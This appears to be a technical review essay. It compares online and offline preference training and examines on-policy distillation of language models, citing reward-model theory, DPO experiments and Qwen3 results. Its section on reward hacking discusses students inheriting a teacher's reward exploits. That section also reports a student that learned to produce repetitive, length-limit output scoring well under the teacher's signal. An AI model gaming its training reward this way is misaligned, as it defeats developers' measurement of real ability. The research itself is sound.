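In most online preference training, a reward model labels the new responses instead of people. It learned what people prefer from the same fixed dataset that offline training uses directly. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue that this reward model gives online training its advantage, because judging responses is easier to learn than writing them. Their account is the strongest rival to the view that models benefit from training on their own text.

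### The information puzzle

Suppose a reward model learns from 10,000 human comparisons between summaries, then labels a million new pairs. The new labels depend on human judgment only through the original comparisons, so they can't contain any information about people's preferences that the comparisons didn't. This follows from the data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory. The policy's own samples add no information about preferences either, because the policy can produce them without human input. Swamy and colleagues also point out that one could in principle compute the best policy for a reward model without sampling, by working backwards from complete responses.

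The puzzle arises only for reward models trained on a fixed dataset. A program that checks whether an attempt reached 77 adds new information about every attempt. Resolving the puzzle may therefore not explain why reinforcement learning outperforms imitation when a program checks the answers.

### When both routes lead to the same policy

Swamy and colleagues proved that the two-stage method and direct likelihood training reach the same policy on any dataset, under two assumptions. The first is that the reward models available to the two-stage method are exactly those that score a response by its log-probability under some policy $\pi$, $\log \pi(y \mid x)$. The second is that training always finds the best solution.

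The proof has two steps. Direct training looks for the policy whose log-probabilities best predict the comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. Reward modeling looks for the scores that best predict the same comparisons. The two searches minimize the same loss over the same set of functions, so they find the same function: $\hat r(y) = \log\hat\pi(y \mid x)$, where $\hat\pi$ is the result of direct training. The second stage then looks for the policy with the highest reward plus entropy, a measure of how varied its responses are:

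$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(y) - \log\pi(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\hat\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\hat\pi)$$

This is at most zero, and it equals zero only when $\pi = \hat\pi$, so reinforcement learning finds the same policy as direct training.

For example, suppose the only possible answers to the primes problem are 77 and 86, and people prefer 77 in 80% of comparisons. The reward model learns to score 77 higher by $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, because $\sigma(1.39)$ is 0.8. The second stage makes each answer's probability proportional to the exponential of its score, so the policy answers 77 four times as often as 86. Direct training reaches the same 80% in one stage. With a KL penalty toward a starting model in place of entropy, the two-stage method matches DPO, provided the policy class contains the best solution.

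### Online and offline DPO on summaries

To find where practice departs from the theorem, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarize forum posts, using the DPO loss with the same settings for both methods. The reward model started from the same fine-tuned model as the policy, with one extra layer to produce a score, and learned from the same human comparisons. For online training, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked ones.

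A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates, which are the percentages of posts for which GPT-4o preferred the model's summary to a human-written one:

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO, starting from the SFT model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
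| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Online training did better than offline training at both sizes. When both started from the same SFT model and ran for the same number of updates, online training scored about 6 points higher. A second pass over the fixed data closed less than half of that gap. Online training also improved the offline DPO model without new human judgments.

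In an experiment on dataset size, Swamy and colleagues trained both methods on smaller and smaller fractions of the comparisons. Online training stayed ahead by a roughly constant 10 to 12 points. (This is more than the difference in the table, which comes from the later version of the paper.)

Several further experiments tested other explanations:

- GPT-4o might happen to favor the style of the online models. But online training on top of offline DPO also improved the regularized likelihood objective, which does not involve GPT-4o.
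- Extra samples might make a solution easier to find even if they contain no new information, much as extra filled-in squares make a Sudoku easier. The researchers nearly tripled the number of prompts for online training, and the win rate hardly changed.
- Reward models might benefit more than policies from the variety in the human dataset, which includes responses from many models. The researchers replaced it with pairs written by the SFT model alone and labeled by GPT-4o. Online training still improved the offline DPO model.

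The test with extra prompts provides little evidence about the value of fresh samples. The policy wrote all its summaries in one batch before training, so they were on-policy only in the loose sense. Tripling the prompts added more text from the same policy, but the usual argument for on-policy data is that new text should be sampled as the policy changes. Swamy and colleagues reject that view mainly because of the information argument, and they did not test it by sampling more often.

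### Judging as the easier task

The theorem assumes perfect optimization and ignores that some functions are harder to learn than others. Swamy and colleagues propose that it fails because of these assumptions. Many problems have a generation–verification gap, meaning that checking a solution is simpler than producing one. For example, a judge only has to check that a route through a maze reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to choose the right direction in every cell.

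The same is true of text. A reward model reads the finished answer to the primes problem and sees that it is 86. A policy at the prefix "2, 3, 5, 7," has to know that writing 9 will probably lead to 86. Formally, its preference for a token $a$ after prefix $s$ has to reflect every response that could follow:

$$Q(s,a) = \log\sum_{y \text{ beginning with } s,a}\exp(r(y))$$

DPO learns the policy directly, so it has to learn this more complicated function, even though its loss looks like that of a reward model.

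Neural network training tends to favor simple functions, so if the true reward is simple, a reward model may find it from few examples, even though it can represent as many functions as a policy of the same size. Reinforcement learning then returns only policies that are optimal for some simple reward, a much smaller set than all policies. The bound for cloning by Foster and colleagues, for example, grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies. If only 1,000 of a million policies were optimal for simple rewards, the logarithm in such a bound would fall from 13.8 to 6.9, and half as many examples would give the same guarantee. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two-stage method is equivalent to likelihood training over the smaller set if the reinforcement learning step is exact and the narrower class is rich enough.

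Two observations support the hypothesis. Separate reward models ranked held-out comparisons more accurately than DPO policies trained on the same data. When the researchers used reward models to pick the best of several summaries, a reward model much smaller than the policy did nearly as well as one the same size as the policy, so judging summaries does not seem to require a large network.

If the hypothesis is right, there should be no gap with unlimited data, because enough comparisons would determine the policy everywhere. The constant lead of 10 to 12 points doesn't support this prediction, but it doesn't contradict it either, because the dataset may be far too small for the methods to converge.

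### Two tests of the hypothesis

If the online advantage comes from judging being easier than writing, it should disappear on tasks where the two are equally hard. Swamy and colleagues constructed two such tasks.

In the first experiment, the models wrote two-word summaries. So little text follows each token that choosing one is almost the same problem as scoring a finished summary. Online training improved the offline DPO model by only about 1 point.

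This result fits both the hypothesis and the alternatives. Cutting the limit from 53 tokens to 5 shortens the horizon, so errors have fewer steps over which to compound. It also reduces the number of possible responses, so a fixed dataset covers a larger share of what the policy might generate.

The second task kept summaries at full length but changed the reward to ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written reference summary appears in the model's summary, in the same order. A judge has to know the reference for each post, and a model that knew the reference could copy it, so judging is no easier than writing. Online training brought no improvement. A second pass of offline training raised the score slightly, so the offline model still had room to improve.

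This is the better test because the horizon did not change. If training on its own text helped a model regardless of how well a reward model could score that text, the gain should have survived. But on-policy text may still matter. The reward model had to predict the ROUGE-L score without seeing the reference, so online training may have failed because its labels were poor. Labeling the same on-policy summaries with their true ROUGE-L scores would test this. If online training then did better than offline training, on-policy text would be valuable whenever the labels are accurate, even on a task where judging is as hard as writing.

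When online training started from the SFT model and used pairs sampled from it, it only matched offline DPO, which also fits the hypothesis poorly. Swamy and colleagues consider this result unsurprising, because the reward model was relabeling the kind of text that GPT-4o had already labeled. But if the advantage came entirely from learning a simple judge first, it should have appeared here too. Online training beat offline DPO only when the responses came from the offline DPO model, whose outputs had shifted away from the text in the dataset. That second round also involved more training, which may explain part of the gain, but the result suggests that the reward model is most useful for labeling text that the fixed dataset lacks.

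### Why the samples are still needed

A reward model can score a summary but can't write one. Working backwards from scores to summaries without sampling would require considering every possible response, and there are about $10^{249}$ of them with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 53 tokens. In practice, trainers have to sample responses, and the most useful ones are those the policy might actually write.

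The information argument also doesn't show that on-policy samples are redundant for a real learner. Tang and colleagues' shuffled dataset contained the same labeled pairs as their online run, and therefore the same information, but training on it with a contrastive loss produced much worse policies on most tasks. A good judge and responses from the current policy may both be necessary, and if so, it makes little sense to credit the whole gap to either.

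### How much easier reward learning is

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, extended the equivalence theorem to models that cannot represent the right answer. With unlimited data, the better method depends on which model is too limited:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best policy** | Two-stage method and DPO tie | DPO does at least as well |
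| **Policy cannot** | Two-stage method does at least as well | They tie if both classes are equivalent; otherwise either can win |

In the bottom left case, online DPO cannot always close the gap, even with a sampling scheme designed to make its updates resemble reinforcement learning, so on-policy text cannot fully replace a good reward model. But in the bottom right case, when the two classes are equivalent, online DPO can beat both other methods. In this analysis, online DPO receives true preferences about its own responses, while the reward model has learned only from the starting model's responses. The puzzle no longer applies here because the new labels add information.

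Shi and colleagues also give an example in which reward learning provably needs less data than DPO. The model writes two tokens, and the reward for the first depends on only $k$ of its $d$ features. A reward model fitted to use few features can reduce its squared error to order $k\log d/n$ with $n$ comparisons. The implied reward of a DPO policy has an error of order $d/n$. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, the first rate is smaller by a factor of about 14, ignoring constants.

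DPO is at a disadvantage here because its probability for the first token must also reflect how good the second token is likely to be. That depends on the starting model and can involve all 1,000 features, so DPO loses the benefit of the simple reward. This is a precise case of the difficulty Swamy and colleagues describe, but the proof relies on a specially built task and an estimator that exploits its structure. In a small experiment with GPT-2 Large and 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a separately learned reward model also did better than DPO's implied reward as data became scarce.

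### Judging without being able to write

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, agree that separate reward models usually generalize better than the implied rewards of a policy, but they dispute that the difficulty of writing correct responses is the reason. They prove that a policy can recognize correct responses without first learning to write them, which would be impossible if that difficulty held back the implied reward. The policy can score every correct response higher than every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$, even if its total probability of writing a correct response grows by no more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$.

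With $\beta = 0.1$ and a margin of 0.5, that factor is about 148. If the starting model wrote a correct response once in a billion attempts, the trained policy could judge responses perfectly and still write a correct one less than once in 6 million attempts.

They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but, in general, very hard to find. Both kinds of reward model started from Pythia-1B. The policy's implied reward picked the valid route on new networks 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the separate reward model, even though the policy itself wrote no valid routes.

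Razin and colleagues argue that implied rewards usually do worse because they rely on exact wording. A separate reward model scores the network's internal representation of a response, which tends to be similar for responses with similar meanings. An implied reward is a product of token probabilities, and making one token more likely can make a synonym in the same place less likely. In one experiment, both kinds of reward model learned to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing, and both ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate reward model was still perfect, but the implied reward was right only about 2% of the time, almost always preferring disagreement.

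The theorem shows that a policy can judge well without writing well, but not that it can learn to judge from as few examples as a reward model. It is therefore compatible with the data advantage in Shi and colleagues' example. But it does weaken the argument that a better reward model is evidence of a generation–verification gap. For instance, the explanation based on wording also fits the ROUGE-L result, since relying on exact words should do little harm when the reward counts matching words.

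### Training with and without a verifier

The argument so far concerns preferences, but a similar question arises for reasoning. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares learners that copy $n$ correct solutions with learners that receive rewards for $n$ of the base model's own attempts. Its argument depends on variation among correct solutions and does not assume that judging a solution is easier than writing one.

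One demonstrator might add the primes below 20 directly, while another first tests every number from 1 to 19. Both reach 77, but the second uses many more tokens. Imitation alone gives the learner no signal to prefer the shorter solution, whereas a reward that favors speed does.

Setlur and colleagues give a model one point for every token of its budget $H$ that remains once it has found the answer. They call a model heterogeneous if its choices lead to widely varying rewards. When the base model is heterogeneous enough, any method that uses $n$ training examples to copy an expert close to the base model loses at least on the order of $H/\sqrt{n}$ points in the worst case. A simple method that trains a verifier and optimizes against it loses at most on the order of $H/n$, if the base model has a reasonable chance of writing solutions clearly better than its average. With a budget of 10,000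 tokens and 10,000 examples, these losses are on the order of 100 points and 1 point. Even the larger loss is only about 1% of the maximum score, and part of it comes from slower solutions rather than wrong answers.

This advantage does not depend on unfamiliar text, because the expert stays close to the base model. In a test on an artificial search task, SFT trained on the base model's own correct attempts. Reinforcement learning against a trained verifier still did better, and its lead grew with the budget and the amount of data. However, reinforcement learning also sampled new text as it trained, so the comparison does not fully control for which model wrote the training text. When the base model's solutions varied little, SFT did better, mainly because the verifier made mistakes.

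Setlur and colleagues tested a verifier on the MATH benchmark without training the policy on its own text. They fine-tuned Llama models on sequences of wrong attempts followed by a correct one, then compared them with the base model plus a verifier that picked the best of several attempts. The verifier's choices reached the same accuracy with an eighth of the tokens when the amount of training data was fixed, or with a sixth of the data when the number of tokens was fixed. The base model received no further training, so the gain came from selection. SFT again did better on problems where solutions varied little.

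Low variation may also explain why SFT matched the experts in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. These experts had already been trained with reinforcement learning, which may have made their solutions more uniform and therefore easier to copy.

### Judges and the text they learn from

Work from 2026 supports the idea that a good judge can be easier to obtain than a good demonstrator. *ReSyn* (2026) used reinforcement learning throughout, which kept the source of the training text the same, and changed only how a language model supplied the rewards. Accuracy rose faster when that model wrote programs to check answers than when it wrote the reference answers, as we would expect if it makes fewer mistakes in stating rules than in solving problems. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), reinforcement learning with a 20-billion-parameter verifier beat SFT on every benchmark, although the SFT data came from a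 120-billion-parameter model. That comparison changes both the source of the training text and the training signal, so we can't tell from it how much the verifier contributed.

The advantage may grow with model size. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) used pairwise judgments to train models on tasks without checkable answers, and the trained model's win rate over its base model rose from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion. The experiment had no offline group, so judging alone may not explain the increase.

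Who wrote the training text also matters for the judge. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter judge to score the work of a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. A judge trained on the policy's own responses improved the policy more than judges trained on other responses. Judges with better scores on standard reward-model tests did not always produce a better policy. But on-policy text was not enough by itself. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter judge on its own responses brought no further improvement to the policy.

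## On-policy distillation, where a teacher scores the student's own text

In on-policy distillation, a teacher, usually a language model that is better at the task, scores every token the student writes. The student is still trained only to imitate the teacher, so this method comes closer than any other to changing only the source of the data. But other things change too, which makes the results harder to interpret.

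### The algorithm

Thinking Machines adapted an ordinary reinforcement learning program, which repeats four steps:

1. Sample responses from the student, and record the log-probability it gave to each token.
2. Run the teacher over the same text, and record the log-probability it gives to each token.
3. Subtract the student's log-probability from the teacher's. The result is the token's advantage.
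4. Raise the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lower the probability of tokens with a negative one, in proportion to its size.

With $\pi_T$ for the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ for the student, the advantage of token $y_t$ can be written as the logarithm of a ratio:

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The teacher only scores text the student has already written, so each response takes a single pass through the teacher's network. Training can also use unfinished responses, which a program that checks final answers cannot score.

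Here are three tokens from a student's failed attempt to add the primes below 20:

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, after "2, 3, 5," | 0.90 | 0.99 | +0.10 |
| 9, after "2, 3, 5, 7," | 0.50 | 0.01 | −3.91 |
| 86, as the final answer | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |

Nearly all of the penalty falls on the 9. The wrong answer, 86, gets a small bonus because it is the correct sum of a list that includes 9. Thinking Machines saw the same pattern in a real response to a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The teacher penalized the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong answer that followed from it.

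If the student had written 11 instead of 9, the advantage would have been $\ln(0.99/0.5)$, or +0.68. The student writes each token half the time, so the average advantage at this prefix is −1.61, which is minus the reverse KL between student and teacher. Maximizing this average therefore minimizes the reverse KL at each prefix.

Suppose that training adjusts the student's raw scores for the two tokens directly, with a learning rate of 0.1. The penalty lowers the score of 9 by $0.1 \times 3.91 \times 0.5$, or about 0.2, and raises the score of 11 by the same amount. This one update reduces the probability of writing 9 from 0.50 to 0.40.

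Song and Zheng point out that when there are more than two possible tokens, penalizing one raises the scores of the others in proportion to the probability the student already gives them. If the student gives 9 a probability of 0.6, 15 a probability of 0.399 and 11 a probability of 0.001, penalizing 9 raises the score of 15 by 399 times as much as that of 11. The method therefore depends on coverage, as reinforcement learning does.

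Some variants reduce this problem by comparing the teacher's and student's probabilities for many tokens at each position. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, compared the student's 1, 4, 16 or 64 most probable tokens, and also tried scoring only the token the student had written. Results were clearly worse only when they used the single most probable token. In their successful runs, the tokens that ranked near the top for both models held 97 to 99% of the probability, so there was little to gain from including less probable tokens.

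Variants also differ in whether a token's score includes the advantages of the tokens after it. Thinking Machines scored each token only by its own advantage. The MiniLLM method adds the advantages of all later tokens, which gives the 7 a score of −3.76 if we count only the three tokens in the table. This penalizes a correct token for the mistake that happened to follow it. Averaged over many responses, the sum correctly penalizes tokens that tend to lead to mistakes, but it is noisy. Thinking Machines found no benefit from counting later tokens. Song and Zheng describe an experiment in which counting later tokens in full made the student's output lose its variety quickly, and giving them less weight worked better.

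### From DAgger to language models

On-policy distillation predates its use in reasoning models. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019) examined how one reinforcement learning policy can learn to copy another. When the student generated the experience, it learned to match the teacher in more of the states it would actually reach. *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) traces the text version from DAgger through a 2020 paper by Lin, Wohlwend and colleagues, which applied imitation learning to distilling models that write one token at a time.

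Two papers from 2023 established the current forms of on-policy distillation. In MiniLLM, Gu and colleagues minimized the reverse KL over whole responses. In GKD, Agarwal and colleagues separated the choice of what share of the training responses the student writes from the choice of which divergence measures the student's distance from the teacher. A researcher can therefore change the source of the text while keeping the divergence fixed.

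MiniLLM needed extra measures to work, including having the teacher help write some of the training text and correcting for length. Song and Zheng note that without these measures, the reverse KL could keep falling while the student learned to write repetitive, very short or meaningless responses.

### The Qwen3 results

Interest in the method grew after the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compared it with reinforcement learning. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on responses from larger Qwen3 models. They then trained two copies of it further on math and code, one with reinforcement learning and the other with on-policy distillation.

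| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | 55.6% | – |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation instead | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation did better than reinforcement learning on every benchmark with a tenth of the compute. The student wrote the training text in both cases, so this result is not evidence for on-policy data. Distillation's lead of 6.8 points on AIME 2024 must come from the training signal. The teacher scored each token rather than each whole attempt, and it was also a larger and better model than the student, with 32 or 235 billion parameters.

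The rise from 55.0% to 74.4% can't be credited to on-policy data either, because no third copy of the model received more off-policy training for comparison. In a separate experiment, Thinking Machines estimated how much off-policy training would match on-policy distillation. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 prompts with answers by another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, and it scored 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps, using about 77,000 prompts. They estimated that further fine-tuning would need about 2 million prompts to reach the same score. By that estimate, distillation takes a ninth of the compute if the fine-tuning data already exist and about a thirtieth if the teacher has to write them.

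Nobody ran that fine-tuning, and the estimate assumes that accuracy keeps rising with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Thinking Machines also took the reinforcement learning result from the Qwen Team. The replication shows that on-policy distillation works well with little compute, but not exactly how much better it is than the alternatives. Off-policy training can also exceed 70%. DeepSeek used the output of its own reasoning model to fine-tune a Qwen3 model of the same size, which scored 86% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek did not disclose how many prompts this took.

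Hong and colleagues compared on-policy distillation with further off-policy training. They first fine-tuned three students with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on their teachers' solutions. They then continued this off-policy training for some copies and switched others to on-policy distillation, using the same prompts and the same number of updates and training responses. The copies that switched solved more AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, whether they had one attempt at each problem or 32.

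This is better evidence for on-policy data than the Qwen3 table. It still doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy data, because the copies that switched trained on reverse KL, while ordinary fine-tuning minimizes forward KL. Each training run also used only one random seed.

### Who uses it

By 2026, several developers had made on-policy distillation part of their standard training. Li and colleagues name the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5, and *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) adds DeepSeek and Kimi. These are all Chinese developers that publish technical reports, and companies that publish less about their training may use the method too.

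A developer training its strongest model has no stronger model to use as a teacher. It can instead train several specialist models, for example in math and programming, and have a single student learn from all of them. Song and Zheng caution that the student does not automatically keep every specialist's strengths.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

The Qwen Team also measured the share of problems the 8-billion-parameter model solved at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning left this share unchanged, while on-policy distillation raised it from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME 2025. The team concluded that a teacher expands the student's reasoning potential. However, each year's competition has only 30 problems, so each increase is one problem.

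Studies that allow more attempts per problem find the opposite. *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B-Base before and after distillation from a 4-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 4.2% to 12.0% with one attempt per problem, but the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 70.0% to 53.3%.

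Cui and colleagues tested whether distillation lets a student solve problems it couldn't solve before. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter student 256 attempts at each AIME problem from 2024 to 2026, before and after training. Where only the trained student succeeded, they gave the untrained one 768 more attempts and checked the solutions by hand. They did this with two different teachers, and in both cases no problem remained that only the trained student could solve. The untrained student solved 73 problems in all, and the trained ones solved 65 and 63. The untrained student's extra attempts make this comparison somewhat unfair to the trained ones, but they don't explain why distillation made no new problems solvable.

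For small models on competition math, then, on-policy distillation mostly increases how often the student writes solutions that it already wrote occasionally. Fine-tuning on outside text can raise the probability of tokens that the student would never have written, and on-policy training can then select among them. This is why Thinking Machines and the Qwen Team both fine-tuned their students before on-policy distillation.

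Hong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on its teacher's solutions for one to four passes through the data before starting on-policy distillation. The number of passes hardly affected the model's accuracy on MATH before distillation, which stayed between 45.7% and 47.1%. But after 100 steps of distillation, accuracy was 45.9% with one pass and 56.2% with four. The success of on-policy distillation therefore depends partly on the off-policy training that comes before it.

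### The teacher's own reinforcement learning

The Qwen3 student received no outcome rewards during distillation, but its teachers had received them in earlier training. The Qwen Team trained the 235-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which raised its score on AIME 2024 from 70.1% to 85.1% in 170 steps. A later stage used rewards for more than 20 kinds of task, some of them from a reward model trained on human preferences. The 1,800 GPU hours cover only the student's training. In the replication by Thinking Machines, the teacher was Qwen3-8B, which had learned by distillation from larger Qwen3 models, so the reinforcement learning took place two models before the student.

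Li and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B separately with two teachers. One was a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained in the same way as the student. The other, JustRL-1.5B, was a copy of the student that other researchers had trained further with reinforcement learning. The larger teacher was slightly better at math, but the student did not improve when trained with it. When trained with JustRL-1.5B, the student closed more than 80% of the gap to its teacher.

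Both students trained on their own text and received a score for every token, so on-policy data and frequent feedback were not enough by themselves. The teacher also needed abilities that the student lacked. DeepSeek had already fine-tuned one student and its teacher, a larger model from the same family, on the same kind of data, so that student may have had little left to learn from it.

The same researchers then reversed the roles, with JustRL-1.5B as the student and the model it came from as the teacher. The student lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. It fell to the same level with the 7-billion-parameter sibling as the teacher, even though this teacher scored higher than the student. A student evidently adopts its teacher's way of working whether or not this makes it more accurate.

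*Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a student does not learn the answers themselves from such a teacher. A teacher with additional reinforcement learning improved its student even when training used only problems the teacher could not solve, but a teacher trained by the same recipe as the student did not help even on problems it always solved.

Hong and colleagues offer a partial explanation. The largest corrections from teachers trained with reinforcement learning came more often at the start of sentences and at points that determine how the student's solution proceeds, such as whether it checks a step. The largest corrections from bigger teachers without that training fell more often on digits and mathematical facts. In the experiments with 7-billion-parameter students, the corrections from the teacher trained with reinforcement learning also reinforced each other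 more, while those from the larger teacher partly canceled each other out.

Thinking Machines measured how much faster a model learns through on-policy distillation than through reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached its teacher's accuracy in fewer than 10 steps, and the total computation fell by a factor of 50 to 100. Training on 5,120 attempts at a single math problem was enough to come close to the teacher. Thinking Machines conclude that most of the work in reinforcement learning is searching for a good strategy, which is easy to teach to another model once it has been found. In the same-family experiments of Zhang and colleagues, SFT taught the student equally well. With either method, someone still has to optimize a teacher for outcomes once before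 other models can copy the result with much less computation.

### Reward hacking

A teacher that learned to exploit flaws in its reward might pass those exploits on to its student. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly, by distilling a teacher known to exploit its reward and checking whether the student does the same. Indirect evidence suggests it would. In Li and colleagues' experiments, students took on their teachers' behavior even when it made them worse. In Thinking Machines' experiment with a fresh base model, the reverse KL fell almost to zero, so the student could differ little from its teacher on text like that in training. An exploit that the student almost never tries might transfer more slowly, for the same reason that a rare token like the 11 gains little from a penalty on other tokens.

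Students can also exploit the teacher's scores. Thinking Machines call reverse KL "unhackable", because a low value always means that the student is doing what the teacher considers probable. Cui and colleagues found a case where this protection failed. They used Qwen3-4B to teach Qwen3-1.7B-Base and compared their output on AIME problems:

| | Accuracy | Responses cut off at the length limit | Severely repetitive responses |
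|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Student before training | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after training | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

Accuracy improved a little, but the student now wrote until it reached the length limit, which the teacher hardly ever did. Yet when Cui and colleagues ranked the untrained student's responses by average advantage, the top responses were long and repetitive, and almost none were correct. With JustRL-1.5B as the teacher of a different student, the top responses were shorter and more often correct, and training went well.

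The likely reason is that repetition is easy to predict. Suppose the student loses 0.3 in advantage per token on ordinary text, so that it loses 300 on a complete answer of 1,000 tokens. If it starts to loop after 200 tokens, it may lose 8 on the first repeated phrase, because the teacher is very unlikely to start a loop. After that, both models give high probability to continuing the loop, and the student loses perhaps 0.001 on each further token. If the response loops until it reaches 8,000 tokens, the student loses about 76 in total, around a quarter of what it loses on the complete answer.

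Leaving responses that hit the length limit out of training raised average accuracy on four math competitions from 10.2% to 13.2%. Starting from a student that had first learned from a teacher's own solutions raised it to 16.4% and prevented the collapse altogether. Larger teachers did not solve the problem.

### Prefixes the teacher would never write

The teacher's scores are useful only if the teacher can continue well from the student's text. Li and colleagues tested this by cutting off a student's responses at different points and having the teacher finish them. After 1,000 tokens of the student's text, the teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's. After 16,000 tokens, its lead was only 2 points. The test used only responses longer than 16,000 tokens, many of which had probably gone wrong early, so the lead may shrink more slowly on ordinary responses.

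This limits how long the training responses can be. When the same researchers varied the maximum length, training worked best at 3,000 and 7,000 tokens. At 500 and 1,000 tokens the student received too little feedback, and at 10,000 and 15,000 tokens training became unstable. In the longest runs, the student's choices first became erratic at the end of its responses, then progressively earlier as training continued. Long agent runs may have the same problem, which would fit the finding that software agents learned more when the teacher carried out some of the actions.

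Student errors might also make the teacher's scores harmful. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B only on problems it often failed, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the teacher. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations they counted, even as the KL divergence from the teacher fell. The same program raised a weaker student's accuracy on GSM8K from 43.6% to 48.2%. Yang and colleagues suggest that a teacher reading a flawed solution mostly shows the student how to continue it rather than correct it.

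The evidence for this explanation is weak. The main test had 30 problems, and three runs of one configuration changed accuracy by −6.7, −20.0 and 0 points. At least two of the eight configurations did not use on-policy distillation. One used a reward for correct answers and another imitated reference solutions, but accuracy fell with those as well, so the cause may be the problems themselves or the difficulty of improving this student. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* found that students can improve even on problems the teacher can't solve, where most of their attempts were presumably wrong. The teacher in that experiment had gone through additional reinforcement learning, while the one used by Yang and colleagues came from the same training recipe as its student. The failure could therefore have happened because the teacher had little to add to the student's training, without any special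 harm from wrong prefixes.

### Mismatched styles of reasoning

A teacher may also reason in a way that the student cannot follow. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with two 4-billion-parameter teachers of similar ability. One was Qwen3-4B, which the Qwen Team had trained to follow instructions, and the other was a base model trained directly with reinforcement learning. The second was the better teacher, and its most probable next tokens overlapped more with the student's from the start. Qwen3-4B's overlap with its student eventually caught up, but that student's accuracy never did. Fine-tuning the student on 200,000 of Qwen3-4B's responses before distillation largely removed the problem.

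Hong and colleagues studied one such failure. The student, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, usually gives short solutions, and its teacher, JustRL-1.5B, reasons at length. The researchers collected points in the untrained student's responses where it could either state its answer or keep reasoning. The student's probability of answering at these points fell from 0.74 to 0.19 after 20 training steps and to 0.07 after 100, below the teacher's 0.30. The student had learned to keep writing, but not how to reason at length. By step 100, 8% of its continuations from these points produced the answer, while the teacher finished correctly from the same points 60% of the time.

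The student's accuracy on MATH declined substantially, but the training loss did not reflect this. On one batch of the student's confused text, the loss fell from 0.79 to 0.06 because the student was learning to match a teacher whose predictions of how to continue the text were uncertain. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to write long solutions, improved with the same teacher.

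Mismatches can hurt models that are already strong. In *On-Policy Delta Distillation* (2026), standard on-policy distillation substantially lowered the scores of Google's Gemma4-E4B-it in math, programming and science. Training can also fail when the student is much smaller than its teacher. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters taught a Qwen3 student with 0.6 billion to solve logic puzzles. The student improved at first, but its performance collapsed midway through training and never reached the teacher's level.

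### A model as its own teacher

Self-distillation does not need a stronger model. The teacher is a version of the student that sees extra information, such as a worked solution or feedback on an earlier attempt. The student writes without this information, and the teacher scores its text. The two models share a style, so mismatched reasoning should be less of a problem, but the teacher can still give misleading scores. Song and Zheng cite a study in which a student closely matched a teacher that had seen the solution, but the student's reasoning still led to wrong answers.

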